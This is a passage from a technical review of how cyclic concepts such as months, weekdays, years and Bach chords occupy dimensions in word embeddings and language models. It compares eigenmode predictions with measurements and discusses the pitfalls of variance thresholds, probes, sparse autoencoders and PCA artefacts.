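Extra width has no effect here because using it would not lower the loss. This conclusion depends on each point having a single embedding. If inputs and outputs have separate embeddings, or if there is another layer between them, the network can also represent modes with negative eigenvalues, which lower a point's score with itself. On the ring, the link table's most negative eigenvalue is −1.96, larger in magnitude than the slowest wave's 1.83. It belongs to a pattern that nearly flips sign at each step, so neighbours land on opposite sides. Such zigzags appeared in both kinds of network. Linking every point to itself, which raises all the eigenvalues by 1, greatly reduced the zigzags.

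### The same ring with different training settings

A network with a layer between input and output can also store the links in that layer as a lookup table and leave the embeddings arbitrary. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained three-layer linear networks of width 512 on the 15-point ring for 10,000 steps, varying the settings to see which solution emerged. They also computed a margin that is positive when the embeddings separate linked points from unlinked ones with almost no contribution from the middle layer.

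| Size of starting embeddings | Learning rate | Regularisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | None | Embeddings reflect the ring, with zigzags; margin 7.87 |
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | None | Weaker preference for the strongest waves |
| 1 | 0.0001 | None | Nearly perpendicular embeddings; margin −0.75 |
| 1 | 0.1 | None | Embeddings reflect the ring more |
| 1 | 0.0001 | Weight decay of 10 | Embeddings reflect the ring more, with zigzags |
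| 1 | 0.001 | Dropout of 0.4 | Embeddings reflect the ring more, with zigzags |

(*Dropout* switches off a random part of the network at each training step.)

The graph, task and width are the same in every row. In the third row, the points spread about equally in every direction, which for 15 points means 14 dimensions after the average is subtracted. In the first row, the spread is concentrated in the strongest waves. Starting conditions and regularisation can therefore change a concept's variance shares as much as width did for the months on Wikipedia. But the number of steps was fixed, so large starting embeddings trained at a low learning rate may have moved too little. Longer runs would show whether the perpendicular arrangement lasts.

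Transformers fell between the two extremes. In a one-layer transformer of width 32, the similarity between points on the ring decreased gradually towards the opposite side, even though opposite points never appeared together in training. The researchers conjecture that the shape was less regular than in the Node2Vec model because transformers mix the geometric solution with a lookup table. They caution that applying these results to natural language is far from straightforward.

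The evidence that width doesn't matter comes from models that are wider than they need to be, rather than from a sweep over widths. The researchers kept the three-layer network at width 512 for the ring, but cut it to 32 or 16 for some of the other graphs, where the geometry persisted.

### Width and competing features together

None of these experiments varies both the width and the number of items that compete with a cyclic concept for dimensions. The autoencoders on text vary the width but keep the vocabulary at 10,000 words. The helper-word tests vary which words accompany the months, but the extra words supply information about the season as well as competing for dimensions.

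*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) treats width and the number of features as separate quantities in the toy model from *Toy Models of Superposition*. It measures how many features the network represents, using a participation ratio of their embedding lengths. If this number is no larger than the width, the represented features can all be perpendicular. If it lies between the width and the total number of features, embeddings must overlap and the network leaves some features out. If it equals the total, the network represents every feature. Because all features are equally important and the measure counts features rather than the dimensions of a group of them, the results don't show how a circle would gain or lose its higher waves.

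A small extension of the twelve-month autoencoder could test this by adding 20 independent features, each present in 15 per cent of documents. Each would have a variance of 0.13, which is less than that of the months' twice-a-year patterns (0.16) but more than that of their remaining patterns (under 0.09). A linear network would then give the months four dimensions at every width from 4 to 24. A ReLU network of width 16 could store all 32 features as opposite pairs, with six pairs for the months and ten for the others, so the months would have six dimensions and no twice-a-year wave. Adding ten more such features would not change the months' dimensions in the linear network, but the ReLU network would need five more dimensions to store the new features as pairs, and at a fixed width the months might get fewer.

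## How dimension counts are estimated and how they mislead

Checking a prediction such as "four dimensions at every width from 4 to 24" requires counting the dimensions of a trained network's embeddings. The exact count is nearly always the maximum possible, so a useful count requires a rule for which directions to include. Different rules can give very different counts for the same points.

### Variance thresholds and the participation ratio

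One rule counts how many principal components, taken in order, are needed to reach 90 or 95 per cent of the variance. The participation ratio needs no threshold. It is the square of the summed variances along the components, divided by the sum of the squared variances. *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (Rahman, Barrett and Last, 2026) explains that the ratio equals 1 when a single component holds all the variance and d when d components share it equally. For the months' eigenvalues in the exponential example, it is 3.73² / 2.88, or about 4.8.

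The table applies these rules to five calculated cases. The exponential kernel is the one from that example, which decays over half the cycle.

| Points | Maximum dimensions | For 90% of variance | For 95% | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve months on a flat circle | 11 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| The same circle with noise half as long as its radius | 11 | 6 | 9 | 2.8 |
| Twelve months, exponential kernel | 11 | 7 | 9 | 4.8 |
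| Seven weekdays, same kernel | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4.1 |
| 365 calendar dates, same kernel | 364 | 12 | 25 | 5.3 |

The last three rows share a kernel, yet the 95 per cent count ranges from 6 to 25. The count for the weekdays can't exceed six, so finding nine for the months and six for the weekdays would not mean that a model represents the two cycles differently. The participation ratio varies much less because squaring the variances gives weak components little influence, but this also makes it poor at detecting weak modes. Removing the months' alternating wave takes away one dimension but lowers the ratio only from 4.8 to 4.6.

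Noise can add more dimensions than the text does. In the second row, each month has a random displacement perpendicular to the circle and to the other months' displacements, since random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are roughly perpendicular to one another. The 95 per cent count rises from two to nine, the same as for the exponential kernel without noise. The participation ratio still separates those two cases, but if each displacement were as long as the circle's radius, the ratio for the flat circle would be 4.9.

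In a language model, much of this noise comes from the wording of prompts. If its effects are independent from one prompt to the next, averaging over a hundred prompts reduces the noise to a tenth of its size, and the circle's 95 per cent count returns to two. Averaging doesn't remove an effect that recurs in every prompt, such as the ambiguity of "May". Karkada and colleagues found that when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer.

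A threshold that keeps only one component of a sine–cosine pair also makes the result unstable. The two waves are equally strong, so noise determines which mixture of them ranks first, and a new set of prompts can give a different direction. Counting whole pairs avoids this.

None of these counts estimates intrinsic dimension. Rahman and colleagues studied 64-dimensional embeddings of satellite data and found a participation ratio of 13.3, whereas their estimate of intrinsic dimension, based on distances between close neighbours, was about 10. For a densely sampled loop, the neighbour-based estimate would be close to one however many embedding dimensions the loop spanned.

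### Frequencies, probes and interventions

Researchers can also measure the *Fourier power* at each frequency. They project every coordinate of the embeddings onto a sine and a cosine of that frequency, then sum the squared results. Dividing this sum by the total over all frequencies gives the frequency's share of the variance. Because the sine and cosine are measured together, a threshold can't keep one and drop the other.

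The number of frequencies can still be a bad guide to the number of dimensions. Suppose the months lie at equal intervals along a straight line from January to December. Reproducing the jump from December back to January takes waves of every frequency, and the six frequencies have 63, 17, 8, 6, 4 and 2 per cent of the power. The exponential kernel gives 61, 17, 9, 6, 5 and 2 per cent. The two power spectra are almost identical, but the line has one dimension, because all six frequencies share one direction, while the exponential kernel's arrangement has eleven. Fourier power also doesn't show whether a linear readout can separate the items, which matters for arithmetic.

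A *probe* is a simple model trained to read a quantity, such as the month's number from 1 to 12, from the embeddings. Giving the probe more principal components shows how many are needed. If the components are waves ordered from slowest to fastest, with no noise, the best linear probe explains 63 per cent of the variation in month number with two components, 79 per cent with four and 88 per cent with six. Month number plotted from January to December is a straight line, which the probe can only approximate by adding waves together, so these percentages are the running totals of the line's Fourier powers.

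The probe can magnify a weak mode as much as it needs to, so its accuracy depends on the order of the modes and not on their sizes. Karkada and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming only that eigenvalues fall as frequency rises. With r components, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/r for a single coordinate, such as a date, and 1/√r for a position on a map. Their Wikipedia embeddings of years followed the predicted rate. But when the number of components reached the number of training years, the probe fitted those years almost perfectly and its error on other years rose sharply. Because there are only twelve months, a probe for months reaches that point with twelve components or fewer.

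Probes show what a researcher can read from an embedding, which may differ from what the model uses. Researchers can test what the model uses more directly by altering embeddings within a chosen subspace and observing the output. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) added noise to subspaces that held the geometry of dates, times and durations. This consistently impaired the model's answers to questions about time, while the same noise in random subspaces had little effect. To get a dimension count from such a test, researchers would look for the smallest subspace they could alter and still change the answers as much as altering all the candidate directions does.

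That count can differ from the variance count in either direction. In the exponential example, the alternating wave holds 2.2 per cent of the variance, and both the 90 and 95 per cent thresholds exclude it. A later layer could scale it to the size of an annual wave with a weight only 3.7 times as large, then use it to distinguish odd months from even ones. Conversely, a model might not use a direction with a large spread. An intervention can also miss a direction that matters if the model holds a second copy of the information elsewhere. Its result applies only to the tasks tested.

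### Waves from almost any smooth data

The months' circle and the years' horseshoe have the sinusoidal components that the eigenvalue account predicts, but principal component analysis finds such components in almost any smooth, ordered data. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008), Diaconis, Goel and Holmes measured how similarly members of the US House of Representatives voted in 2005 and used those similarities to place the members in a low-dimensional space, where they formed horseshoes. Their mathematical explanation uses an exponential kernel, the same form that Karkada and colleagues fit to months and years. A horseshoe therefore shows an ordering in which similarity fades with distance, but not whether the similarity came from voting, word counts or the demands of a task.

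Even a random walk produces these waves. Suppose each year's embedding equals the previous year's plus a step of fixed length in a new random direction. For a long walk in a high-dimensional space, the principal components are close to cosines with half a wave, one wave, one and a half waves and so on across the sequence of years. The first four components account for 61, 15, 7 and 4 per cent of the variance. Proposition 3 gives the same waves and shares for an exponential kernel that decays very slowly. Karkada and colleagues list *Lissajous curves*, the looping figures made by plotting two sine waves against each other, among their theory's new predictions and confirm them for calendar years on Wikipedia, but the random walk would trace these curves too.

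Neuroscientists have met the same problem. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) describes waves that appear in the components even though the data contain no oscillation. In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording attribute the waves to signals that are smooth in time or space, or that are shifted copies of one another. They warn that very different datasets can have similar components. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) notes that phantom oscillations typically have a different frequency in each component, and that the lower frequencies explain more variance, so finding waves in this order doesn't show that the data oscillate.

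The appendix of *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through one mechanism. Suppose every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), scaled by a factor aᵢ. The responses then occupy one dimension. If neuron i's signal also has a small time shift τᵢ, because the researchers recorded the neurons in different sessions, its response is approximately

aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

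where z′ is the slope of the signal. The slope rises above zero and then falls below it, so it looks like a wave, and it adds a second dimension. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 30 per cent of the signal's, the extra components hold about 4 per cent of the variance, enough to affect a strict threshold.

A language model produces all the coordinates of an embedding at once, so differences between recording sessions can't add dimensions to its embeddings. If the coordinates peak at slightly different months, the extra dimensions are part of the model's representation. Smoothness doesn't make the count wrong either, because a horseshoe spans two dimensions whatever produced it. But smoothness does mean that neither the count nor the waves can show that co-occurrence is the cause.

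### Predictions that smoothness alone does not make

The relative sizes of the waves are a more specific test if researchers first measure the kernel in the text. Exponential and bell-shaped kernels both rank the annual circle first, but they predict very different shares for the later waves. The test is much weaker if researchers instead choose the decay distance that best fits the embeddings, because a wide range of smooth data will fit the prediction for some distance.

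Mode order is informative when co-occurrences in the text predict an order other than slowest wave first. In Bach's chorales, for example, chord co-occurrences put a fast wave ahead of slower ones. *From Neurons to Neutrons* uses a similar argument for a network trained on nuclear physics. The network's embeddings of proton number separated even from odd numbers and showed other periodic patterns that the researchers would not expect from noise. An even–odd split is the fastest wave possible over whole numbers, whereas phantom oscillations put the slowest wave first.

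Changing the corpus is an even stronger test, because the months keep their order while the prediction changes. If a new corpus shortened the exponential kernel's decay distance from σ = 1 to σ = 0.2, the once-a-year pair's share should fall from 61 to 39 per cent. Karkada and colleagues ran a simple version of this test in their helper-word experiment. Seasonal words restored the order of the months but number words did not, a difference that a general tendency of smooth data to form waves cannot explain.

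### Fitting a shape chosen in advance

Principal component analysis can miss a concept's geometry if other variation in the embeddings is larger. The method that Tiblias and colleagues introduced, *supervised multi-dimensional scaling*, starts from a proposed shape instead. For a circular calendar, it gives each pair of dates the straight-line distance between their positions on a circle. It then looks for a linear map W from the model's internal states into a space of m dimensions that best reproduces those distances, by minimising

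sum over pairs of (|W(xᵢ − xⱼ)|² − dᵢⱼ²)²

where xᵢ is the state for date i and dᵢⱼ is the desired distance. The researchers score the fit on dates that they did not use to find the map, and repeat the process for lines, semicircles, clusters and other shapes.

The analysis used three dimensions throughout because that was enough for every proposed shape, and results were reportedly similar with more. We should expect this for a circle, because the desired distances all fit in a plane and extra dimensions add nothing. Clusters should behave differently, because the method puts every pair of clusters at the same distance. Three dimensions can hold at most four equidistant points, the corners of a tetrahedron, and twelve equidistant months would need eleven dimensions.

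A fit that stops improving at two dimensions therefore doesn't mean that the months occupy only two. The map W can discard the saddle and the finer ripples, and it can enlarge a circle that holds a tiny share of the variance. The fit levels off at the number of dimensions the proposed shape needs. To test the eigenvalue account, researchers could take the desired distances from the text's kernel, which would include the ripples, and check whether each added pair of dimensions improves the fit by the predicted amount.

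Choosing between shapes is also difficult. Tiblias and colleagues found that different shapes often had similar scores, so they repeated ten-fold cross-validation five times and preferred a shape only if it beat every alternative by a statistically significant margin.

### Counting the features of a sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites each internal state of a model as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers often treat each direction, or *atom*, as one concept, so the number of atoms that respond to months can seem to be the dimension of the months. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how these atoms represent curved shapes.

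In *capture*, a small fixed group of atoms spans the subspace that contains the shape, with no more atoms than dimensions. In *shattering*, different atoms cover different parts of the shape, for example one atom for each weekday. In *dilution*, many overlapping atoms represent the shape together. The number of atoms would be a fair estimate of the subspace dimension only in capture.

Their theorem guarantees that an idealised sparse decoder captures the shape if the reconstruction is accurate, some group of k atoms spans the shape's k dimensions, and the atoms are close enough to perpendicular. This last condition requires the cosine similarity between any two atoms in the dictionary to be below 1/(2k − 1). That limit is 1/3 for a flat circle but only 1/21 for months in eleven dimensions, so the condition is harder to meet for concepts with many ripples.

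The researchers first tested this on artificial data made by adding together a few shapes at a time from a set of 48, including circles, spheres and helices. The autoencoder captured the shapes best when it used about four atoms for each input. With fewer atoms, unrelated shapes shared them, and with many more, redundant atoms became active.

They then trained five types of sparse autoencoder on the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, and picked atoms one at a time to reconstruct each concept. The variance explained kept growing well after the number of atoms passed the concept's own dimension, then levelled off. The autoencoders were therefore in the dilution regime, and counting atoms would overstate the dimension. For historical years, most of the autoencoders learned some atoms that responded to the final digit, repeating every ten years, and others that carried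 information about the decade.

Identifying which atoms belong together is also difficult. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* grouped atoms that pointed in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared the top three atoms for each of colours, weekdays and temperature, and found that similarity of direction did not separate the three concepts. Atoms that span a subspace can be nearly perpendicular, and atoms for neighbouring parts of a curve need not point the same way.

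Grouping atoms by their patterns of joint activity worked better. The researchers fitted an *Ising model*, originally a model of magnets, which assigns a coupling to each pair of atoms. The coupling is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if one tends to be inactive when the other is active. Strong couplings of either sign can mark atoms that represent the same concept. The method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still regard it as an unreliable workaround, because many atoms respond to more than one concept.

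Once researchers have a group of atoms, they can project the model's internal states onto the subspace those atoms span. In the comparison by Bhalla and colleagues, this projection represented the weekdays and colours most faithfully. But it used only three atoms for each concept, so it could show at most three of the weekdays' six possible dimensions.

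## Measurements in word embeddings

The spectrum of a text and the geometry it produces are easiest to compare in word embeddings, because both can be calculated from one co-occurrence table. Researchers can skip training and *diagonalise* M\*, calculating its eigenvectors and eigenvalues directly. Embeddings made this way contain the strongest eigenmodes by construction, so they can't show whether training would have learned those eigenmodes.

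Nearly all the measurements of months, years and chords have this limitation. Karkada and colleagues computed their 2026 Wikipedia embeddings by diagonalising the table for 25,000 words, although they call the embeddings trained. Storan and colleagues diagonalised tables that contain only the twelve months or the 24 chords.

The evidence about training comes from the 2025 paper by Karkada and colleagues, which used gradient descent (gradually adjusting embeddings to reduce a loss) and found a close match between word2vec and a simplified model. But that match covers the strongest patterns of the whole vocabulary, not the weaker waves of the months. One could test the months directly by training word2vec on the 2026 corpus and comparing their spread along each component with the eigenvalues.

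Diagonalised embeddings can still answer a narrower question: is real text symmetric enough for a simple formula to predict its eigenmodes?

### Exponential kernels for months and years

The 2026 corpus is a dump of English Wikipedia from November 2023, with 3.37 million articles and 2.72 billion tokens. Karkada and colleagues counted pairs of words up to 16 places apart, with weights falling from 16 for adjacent words to 1 for the most distant. They then plotted the entries of M\* against the time between two months or two years and fitted an exponential kernel to each plot.

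The fit for months is excellent except on the diagonal. Some of the entries for years are negative, because years far apart appear together less often than they would by chance, and an exponential can't go below zero. The researchers therefore added a constant to every entry before fitting. The constant doesn't affect the predicted shape, because subtracting the average embedding removes it.

The researchers took the kernel's parameters from the co-occurrence table, not from the embeddings, so the comparison is a fair test of the formulas. The predicted frequencies matched, including the non-integer frequencies for years, and so did the relative amplitudes of the waves. The same formula also described the 365 calendar dates once the researchers had turned phrases such as "January 1" into single words. They show these matches as plots of curves rather than a table of variance shares, so the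 results support the predicted shape more than any particular dimension count.

The absolute amplitudes usually did not match, because negative modes subtract from positive ones in the fitted entries of M\* but add to them in the embeddings. Suppose the positive modes contribute 1.0 to the once-a-year wave and the negative modes 0.2. The fitted amplitude is then 0.8, but the amplitude in the embeddings is 1.2. If the contributions to the twice-a-year wave are 0.4 and 0.08, the amplitudes are 0.32 in the fit and 0.48 in the embeddings. The second wave's amplitude is still 40 per cent of the first's in both cases.

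The relative amplitudes stay the same in this example because the proportion of negative modes is the same at both frequencies. The theory doesn't guarantee equal proportions, so the match on Wikipedia is an empirical finding.

The curve for years also has small kinks at the two world wars, because so many Wikipedia articles discuss those years. These kinks disturb the symmetry, and a kernel that depends only on the time between two years cannot represent them.

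### Diagonal entries and variance shares

The misfit on the diagonal shifts every eigenvalue by the same amount. This doesn't change the order of the modes, but it does change their shares of the variance, because the same shift is proportionally larger for a weak mode than for a strong one.

In the earlier example of twelve months with an exponential kernel (σ = 1), raising the diagonal from 1.31 to 1.51 adds 0.2 to each of the eleven eigenvalues. In the text, a month's name would then appear near another occurrence of itself about 7.2 times as often as chance predicts, instead of 4.8 times.

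| Measure | Original diagonal | Diagonal raised by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the once-a-year pair | 61% | 45% |
| Share of the twice-a-year pair | 17% | 18% |
| Share of all higher frequencies | 22% | 37% |
| Dimensions for 90% of the variance | 7 | 9 |
| Dimensions for 95% of the variance | 9 | 10 |
| Participation ratio | 4.8 | 7.3 |

A lower diagonal can change the exact number of dimensions. Lowering it by 0.1 makes the three weakest eigenvalues negative, so embeddings built from the positive eigenvalues of the months' own table have eight dimensions instead of eleven. A kernel can therefore fit every pair of different months perfectly and still give the wrong count.

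### Reading the year from an embedding

Proposition 4 in the 2026 paper is the precise form of the 1/r limit on a linear probe's error. It applies to evenly spaced items on a loop, or on a grid whose edges wrap around, and assumes that eigenvalues never increase with frequency. Let D be the number of coordinates, L the number of positions along each one, and V the volume of a ball of radius 1 in D dimensions (2 for a line, π for a map). If ε² is the squared error as a fraction of the coordinates' total variance, the best probe with r components satisfies

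ε²(r) ≤ (6/π²) · L²/(L² − 1) · 1 / [(r/V)^(1/D) − √D/2]

For a single coordinate this becomes

ε²(r) ≤ (12/π²) · L²/(L² − 1) · 1/(r − 1)

With 121 positions and 20 components, the bound is 6.4 per cent and the exact error is 5.6 per cent. If the positions were the years from 1900 to 2020, that would be a typical error of about eight years.

Karkada and colleagues tested those years and found that their Wikipedia embeddings matched this rate. For each number of components, they ran 100 trials, each with 60 randomly chosen years for training and 60 for testing.

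The test error peaked at 60 components, the *interpolation threshold*, where the probe has as many adjustable weights as training examples. There it can fit every training year exactly, but only by giving very large weights to weak components, which magnifies their noise on the test years. With more components, many exact fits exist, and the method uses the one with the smallest weights, so the test error falls again. *Ridge regression*, which penalises large weights, removed the peak. The peak therefore reflects the number of training years, not the number of dimensions they occupy.

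The test also has a weakness as evidence for the theory, because Proposition 4 assumes a loop, but the years lie on a line. On a loop, the coordinate jumps from its highest value back to its lowest, and it takes many waves to approximate a jump closely. If we repeat the calculation for a line, which has no jump, using the waves from Proposition 3 and σ = 1, four components leave less than 1 per cent of the squared error, compared with 24 per cent on a loop. When the number of components r is large, the error on a line falls as 1/r³, so doubling r cuts it to about an eighth, instead of a half on a loop.

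Neither result contradicts Proposition 4, which only sets an upper limit, but the 1/r rate in the data needs further explanation. The association between years may decay within a few years, so that the first dozen or so components behave much as they would on a loop and the faster fall starts later. Noise in the weaker components could also slow the fall.

### Months in 17 million words

Storan and colleagues report more measurements for the months from text8, a much smaller sample of Wikipedia. The word "may" appeared 19,115 times, about six times as often as the other months, so they kept an occurrence only if a number came directly before it, two numbers followed it, or another month was next to it. This left 3,129 occurrences, similar to the other months, and raised the average match between theory and embeddings from 0.90 to 0.96.

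The researchers measured the symmetry by replacing each entry of the month table with the average for all pairs the same number of months apart. The seven averages replace 78 distinct entries and account for most of the variation (R² = 0.87). They also used these averages to predict the month embeddings and compared the predictions with the eigenvectors of the original table.

0.96 is the average cosine similarity between a month's predicted and actual positions in the first four components, where 1 means the same direction. The theory doesn't specify the orientation of each plane, so the researchers rotated or reflected the predictions to fit. This adjustment raises the similarity even for wrong predictions, which is why shuffling the month names gave an average of 0.35 instead of zero. Successive months were typically 31° apart in the once-a-year plane and 66° apart in the twice-a-year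 plane, compared with predictions of 30° and 60°.

Only these first two pairs are clear. The cosine is also a poor test of variance shares, because resizing a circle doesn't change the directions of the points on it. The eigenvalues are more useful. They average 1.88 in the first pair and 0.82 in the second, a ratio of 2.3. An exponential kernel gives this ratio if it decays over slightly less than two months. The σ = 1 kernel, which decays over six months, gives the same ratio if we raise its diagonal by 0.3. The third pair's eigenvalues would be about 0.46 with the first kernel and 0.61 with the second. Two clear pairs are therefore not enough to determine the kernel or the number of dimensions that follow.

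### Chords in Bach's chorales

Storan and colleagues used the chord data to test a richer symmetry and a third plane. They reduced 371 chorales to 24,374 chords, of which 78 per cent were major or minor triads, and counted pairs of chords up to three places apart. Transposition and inversion together reduce the 300 distinct entries of the triad table to 19 averages, which explain 82.2 per cent of the table's variation. Transposition alone gives 26 averages, which explain only slightly more, 83.0 per cent. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to 82.2 per cent.

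The researchers tested a stricter symmetry, in which co-occurrence depends only on the general type of move that links two chords. The chords would then gain most of their dimensions in blocks of four, instead of the blocks of two expected under the looser symmetry. The stricter symmetry explained just 43.5 per cent of the variation, and the looser one fits the chorales far better.

The strongest plane contains the circle of fifths. The table shows how well the theory matched this plane and the next two. The third column gives the fraction of each plane that belongs to its predicted type of pattern. The fraction expected by chance is 17 per cent.

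| Plane | Predicted turn per semitone | Fraction of predicted type | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150° | 96% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 60° | 87% | 0.94 |
| 3 | 90° | 66% | 0.80 |

The patterns also carried over to held-out music. The researchers split the chorales into halves ten times and used one half to predict the embeddings of the other. The symmetric averages did nearly as well as the full table, which needed about 50 chorales to reach the cosine of 0.89 that the symmetric averages reached with only 12.

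When the researchers varied the maximum distance at which two chords counted as a pair, the first two planes hardly changed, the third changed somewhat, and the eigenvalues changed noticeably more. A dimension count based on a variance threshold can therefore depend on that distance, even when the music and its symmetry stay the same.

For comparison, ChordBERT, a small transformer trained by gradient descent to fill in missing chords, also contained the circle of fifths in its third layer, with a cosine of 0.91 compared with 0.29 for shuffled chords. The researchers chose that layer because the pattern was especially clear there. They estimated the kernel from the network's internal states rather than from chord counts, so the result shows that the network has the symmetry, but not that its variance shares follow the spectrum of the music.

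### Weaker agreement in later modes

Later modes are easier to disturb because their eigenvalues lie closer together. In the σ = 1 example, the first three gaps between successive eigenvalue pairs are 0.81, 0.16, and 0.05. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, a disturbance of size 0.05 can tilt the once-a-year plane by at most about 4° and the twice-a-year plane by at most about 18°, but it can mix the third and fourth pairs with almost no limit.

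For the text8 months, the first two eigenvalues are 2.17 and 1.59. They would be equal under exact symmetry, so by Weyl's theorem the departure from symmetry has a size of at least 0.29. The first and second pairs of eigenvalues are about 1.06 apart, so their planes stay recognisable. If the third pair lies between 0.46 and 0.61, as the two kernels above suggest, it is only 0.21 to 0.36 from the second, a gap about as large as the departure from symmetry.

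Too little text causes some of the disturbance. Storan and colleagues examined this with star names in four old astronomy books, which contain 131,000 words and mention 39 stars and constellations often enough to use. The first three components matched the objects' positions in the sky with an average cosine of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled names. The next five, which should hold the finer patterns, reached 0.39 against 0.27. The researchers had selected the books because objects close together in the sky tended to appear close together in the text, which favours the result for the first three components.

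They then simulated books of the same length whose statistics were perfectly symmetric apart from random variation in the counts. The simulated books matched the theory no better than the real ones did, and reached a cosine of 0.92 only with 32 to 64 times as much text. A poor match in a small corpus is therefore weak evidence against the theory.

More text won't remove every departure from the kernel's predictions. The kinks at the world wars remain in 2.72 billion tokens, and "May" still has a second meaning. Such irregularities can occupy separate directions or mix with weak waves of similar strength. A count of the dimensions for months or years then includes these irregularities as well as the predicted waves, and they probably make up a larger share of the total as we include weaker dimensions.

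## Measurements in language models

"January" has one embedding in word2vec but many internal states in a language model. The model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a list of d numbers for every *token* (a word or piece of a word). These numbers depend on both the token and the text before it. To measure how many dimensions the months occupy, researchers must choose a prompt, a token and a layer, and each choice can change the result.

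### Two dimensions that change the answer

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues grouped the atoms of sparse autoencoders by direction, without choosing a concept in advance, and rebuilt the models' states from one group at a time. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small (width 768), the states rebuilt from three of the groups formed circles, one with the weekdays in order, one with the months and one with the years of the twentieth century. Weekday and month circles also appeared in Mistral 7B (width 4,096).

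The circles usually lay in the second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity, which set each point's distance from the centre, so the whole shape was closer to a cone. A count of the group's dimensions would include the intensity component, although it is unrelated to calendar order.

To find such groups automatically, the researchers scored how *reducible* each one was. A feature is reducible if some rotation splits it into statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as a separate direction for each breed of dog. They scored two neighbouring components at a time. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2 small, those for weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th as candidates for irreducible features.

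These scores don't extend easily to more than two dimensions. One score is the largest share of points that a single hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions, can pass through. For twelve months on a flat circle, the score is two-twelfths because a line meets a circle at no more than two points. If the same months span eleven dimensions, a hyperplane can pass through eleven of them, so the score rises to eleven-twelfths. The months would then look highly reducible even if the once-a-year circle still held most of their spread.

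The researchers next tested whether models use the circles. Their prompts, such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is", covered all 144 combinations of a month and a duration of up to twelve months. A similar set of 49 prompts covered the weekdays. Llama 3 8B (width 4,096) answered 143 of the month prompts correctly and Mistral answered 125. GPT-2 small answered only 10 correctly even though it has a month circle, so having the circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

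In many layers of Llama and Mistral, the top two components at the month or weekday token formed a circle. The researchers fitted a linear map from the top five components to a circle in two dimensions, then moved the state to a different month's position on that circle. They set everything outside those two dimensions to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this edit changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole state with the one for the other month.

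Two dimensions can therefore produce most of the effect, but the later dimensions may still contribute. Replacing all five components usually had less effect than moving the state around the circle. However, the five-component test left the rest of the state unchanged, so other copies of the original month could still influence the answer, while the circle test erased those copies. A fairer comparison would erase everything else in both tests, then check whether adding the twice-a-year pair makes the model confuse neighbouring months less often.

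The plane also depends on how researchers find it. Engels and colleagues scored interventions on the weekday task in Mistral, where a negative score means the model favours the new day's answer. A plane fitted to the task prompts at layer 8 scored −2.58 at that layer but 0.03 at layer 6. The sparse autoencoder's plane, also from layer 8, scored −2.01 there and −2.32 at layer 6. A plane fitted to a few dozen prompts can therefore include directions specific to one layer.

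Phrases about times of day could raise the number of dimensions available to the weekdays. In layer 30 of Mistral, the state for the "very early" version of each weekday lay towards the previous weekday on the circle, and the state for the "very late" version lay towards the next. If such phrases fill the gaps between weekdays, the circle contains more than seven points, and the six-dimension limit for seven points no longer applies.

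The study's main results are circles and interventions, and they do not include variance shares or a corpus spectrum. They identify two dimensions that matter for a task but do not show how many dimensions the weekdays or months occupy.

### Beyond the first two components

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) plots colours, years and dates in three principal components. Gurnee and colleagues compare the resulting curves to the seam of a baseball, the shape their packing simulation produced in three dimensions.

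The saddle of the months is a circle plus a single twice-a-year wave, and its points lie at different distances from the centre. A seam looks similar, but it lies on a ball, so all its points are equally far from the centre. This requires an additional three-times-a-year wave in the same two dimensions as the once-a-year wave. The seam therefore has three frequencies in three dimensions, whereas exact translation symmetry would put each frequency in its own plane. Researchers could distinguish the two shapes by measuring the Fourier power in the first two components.

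Karkada and colleagues compared how Gemma 2 2B (width 2,304) represents months and years with the predictions of a kernel they had measured in Wikipedia text. They gave the model prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and "In the year 1776", and recorded the state at the last token after each of the model's 26 layers. They then plotted the principal components of these states beside the predicted curves. As predicted, the months formed a closed loop, and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open, rippled curve.

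The evidence consists of similar plots and similar tables of dot products. It doesn't include the variance share of each pair of waves. Wikipedia is also only a stand-in for the much larger collection of text that Google used to train Gemma.

The number of dimensions the months occupy can change with the prompt, even though the model's weights stay the same. The ambiguous word "May", for example, stays off the circle in every layer when the prompt is only the month's name, but context corrects its position. If the other eleven months lay on a flat circle and May were displaced from its proper place by one radius at right angles to the plane, the first two components would hold 94.4 per cent of the variance instead of 100, and reaching 95 per cent would take three components instead of two.

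Years get extra dimensions because Gemma makes each digit a separate token, and the recorded state belongs to the last one. The states for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are therefore similar, which shows up as bright stripes in the table of dot products. In the simplest case, sharing a last digit makes two years more similar by a fixed amount, which adds nine equally strong dimensions to those of the smooth curve. If the last two digits matter, the total can reach 99. A kernel that decays steadily with the time between two years can't predict any of these extra dimensions.

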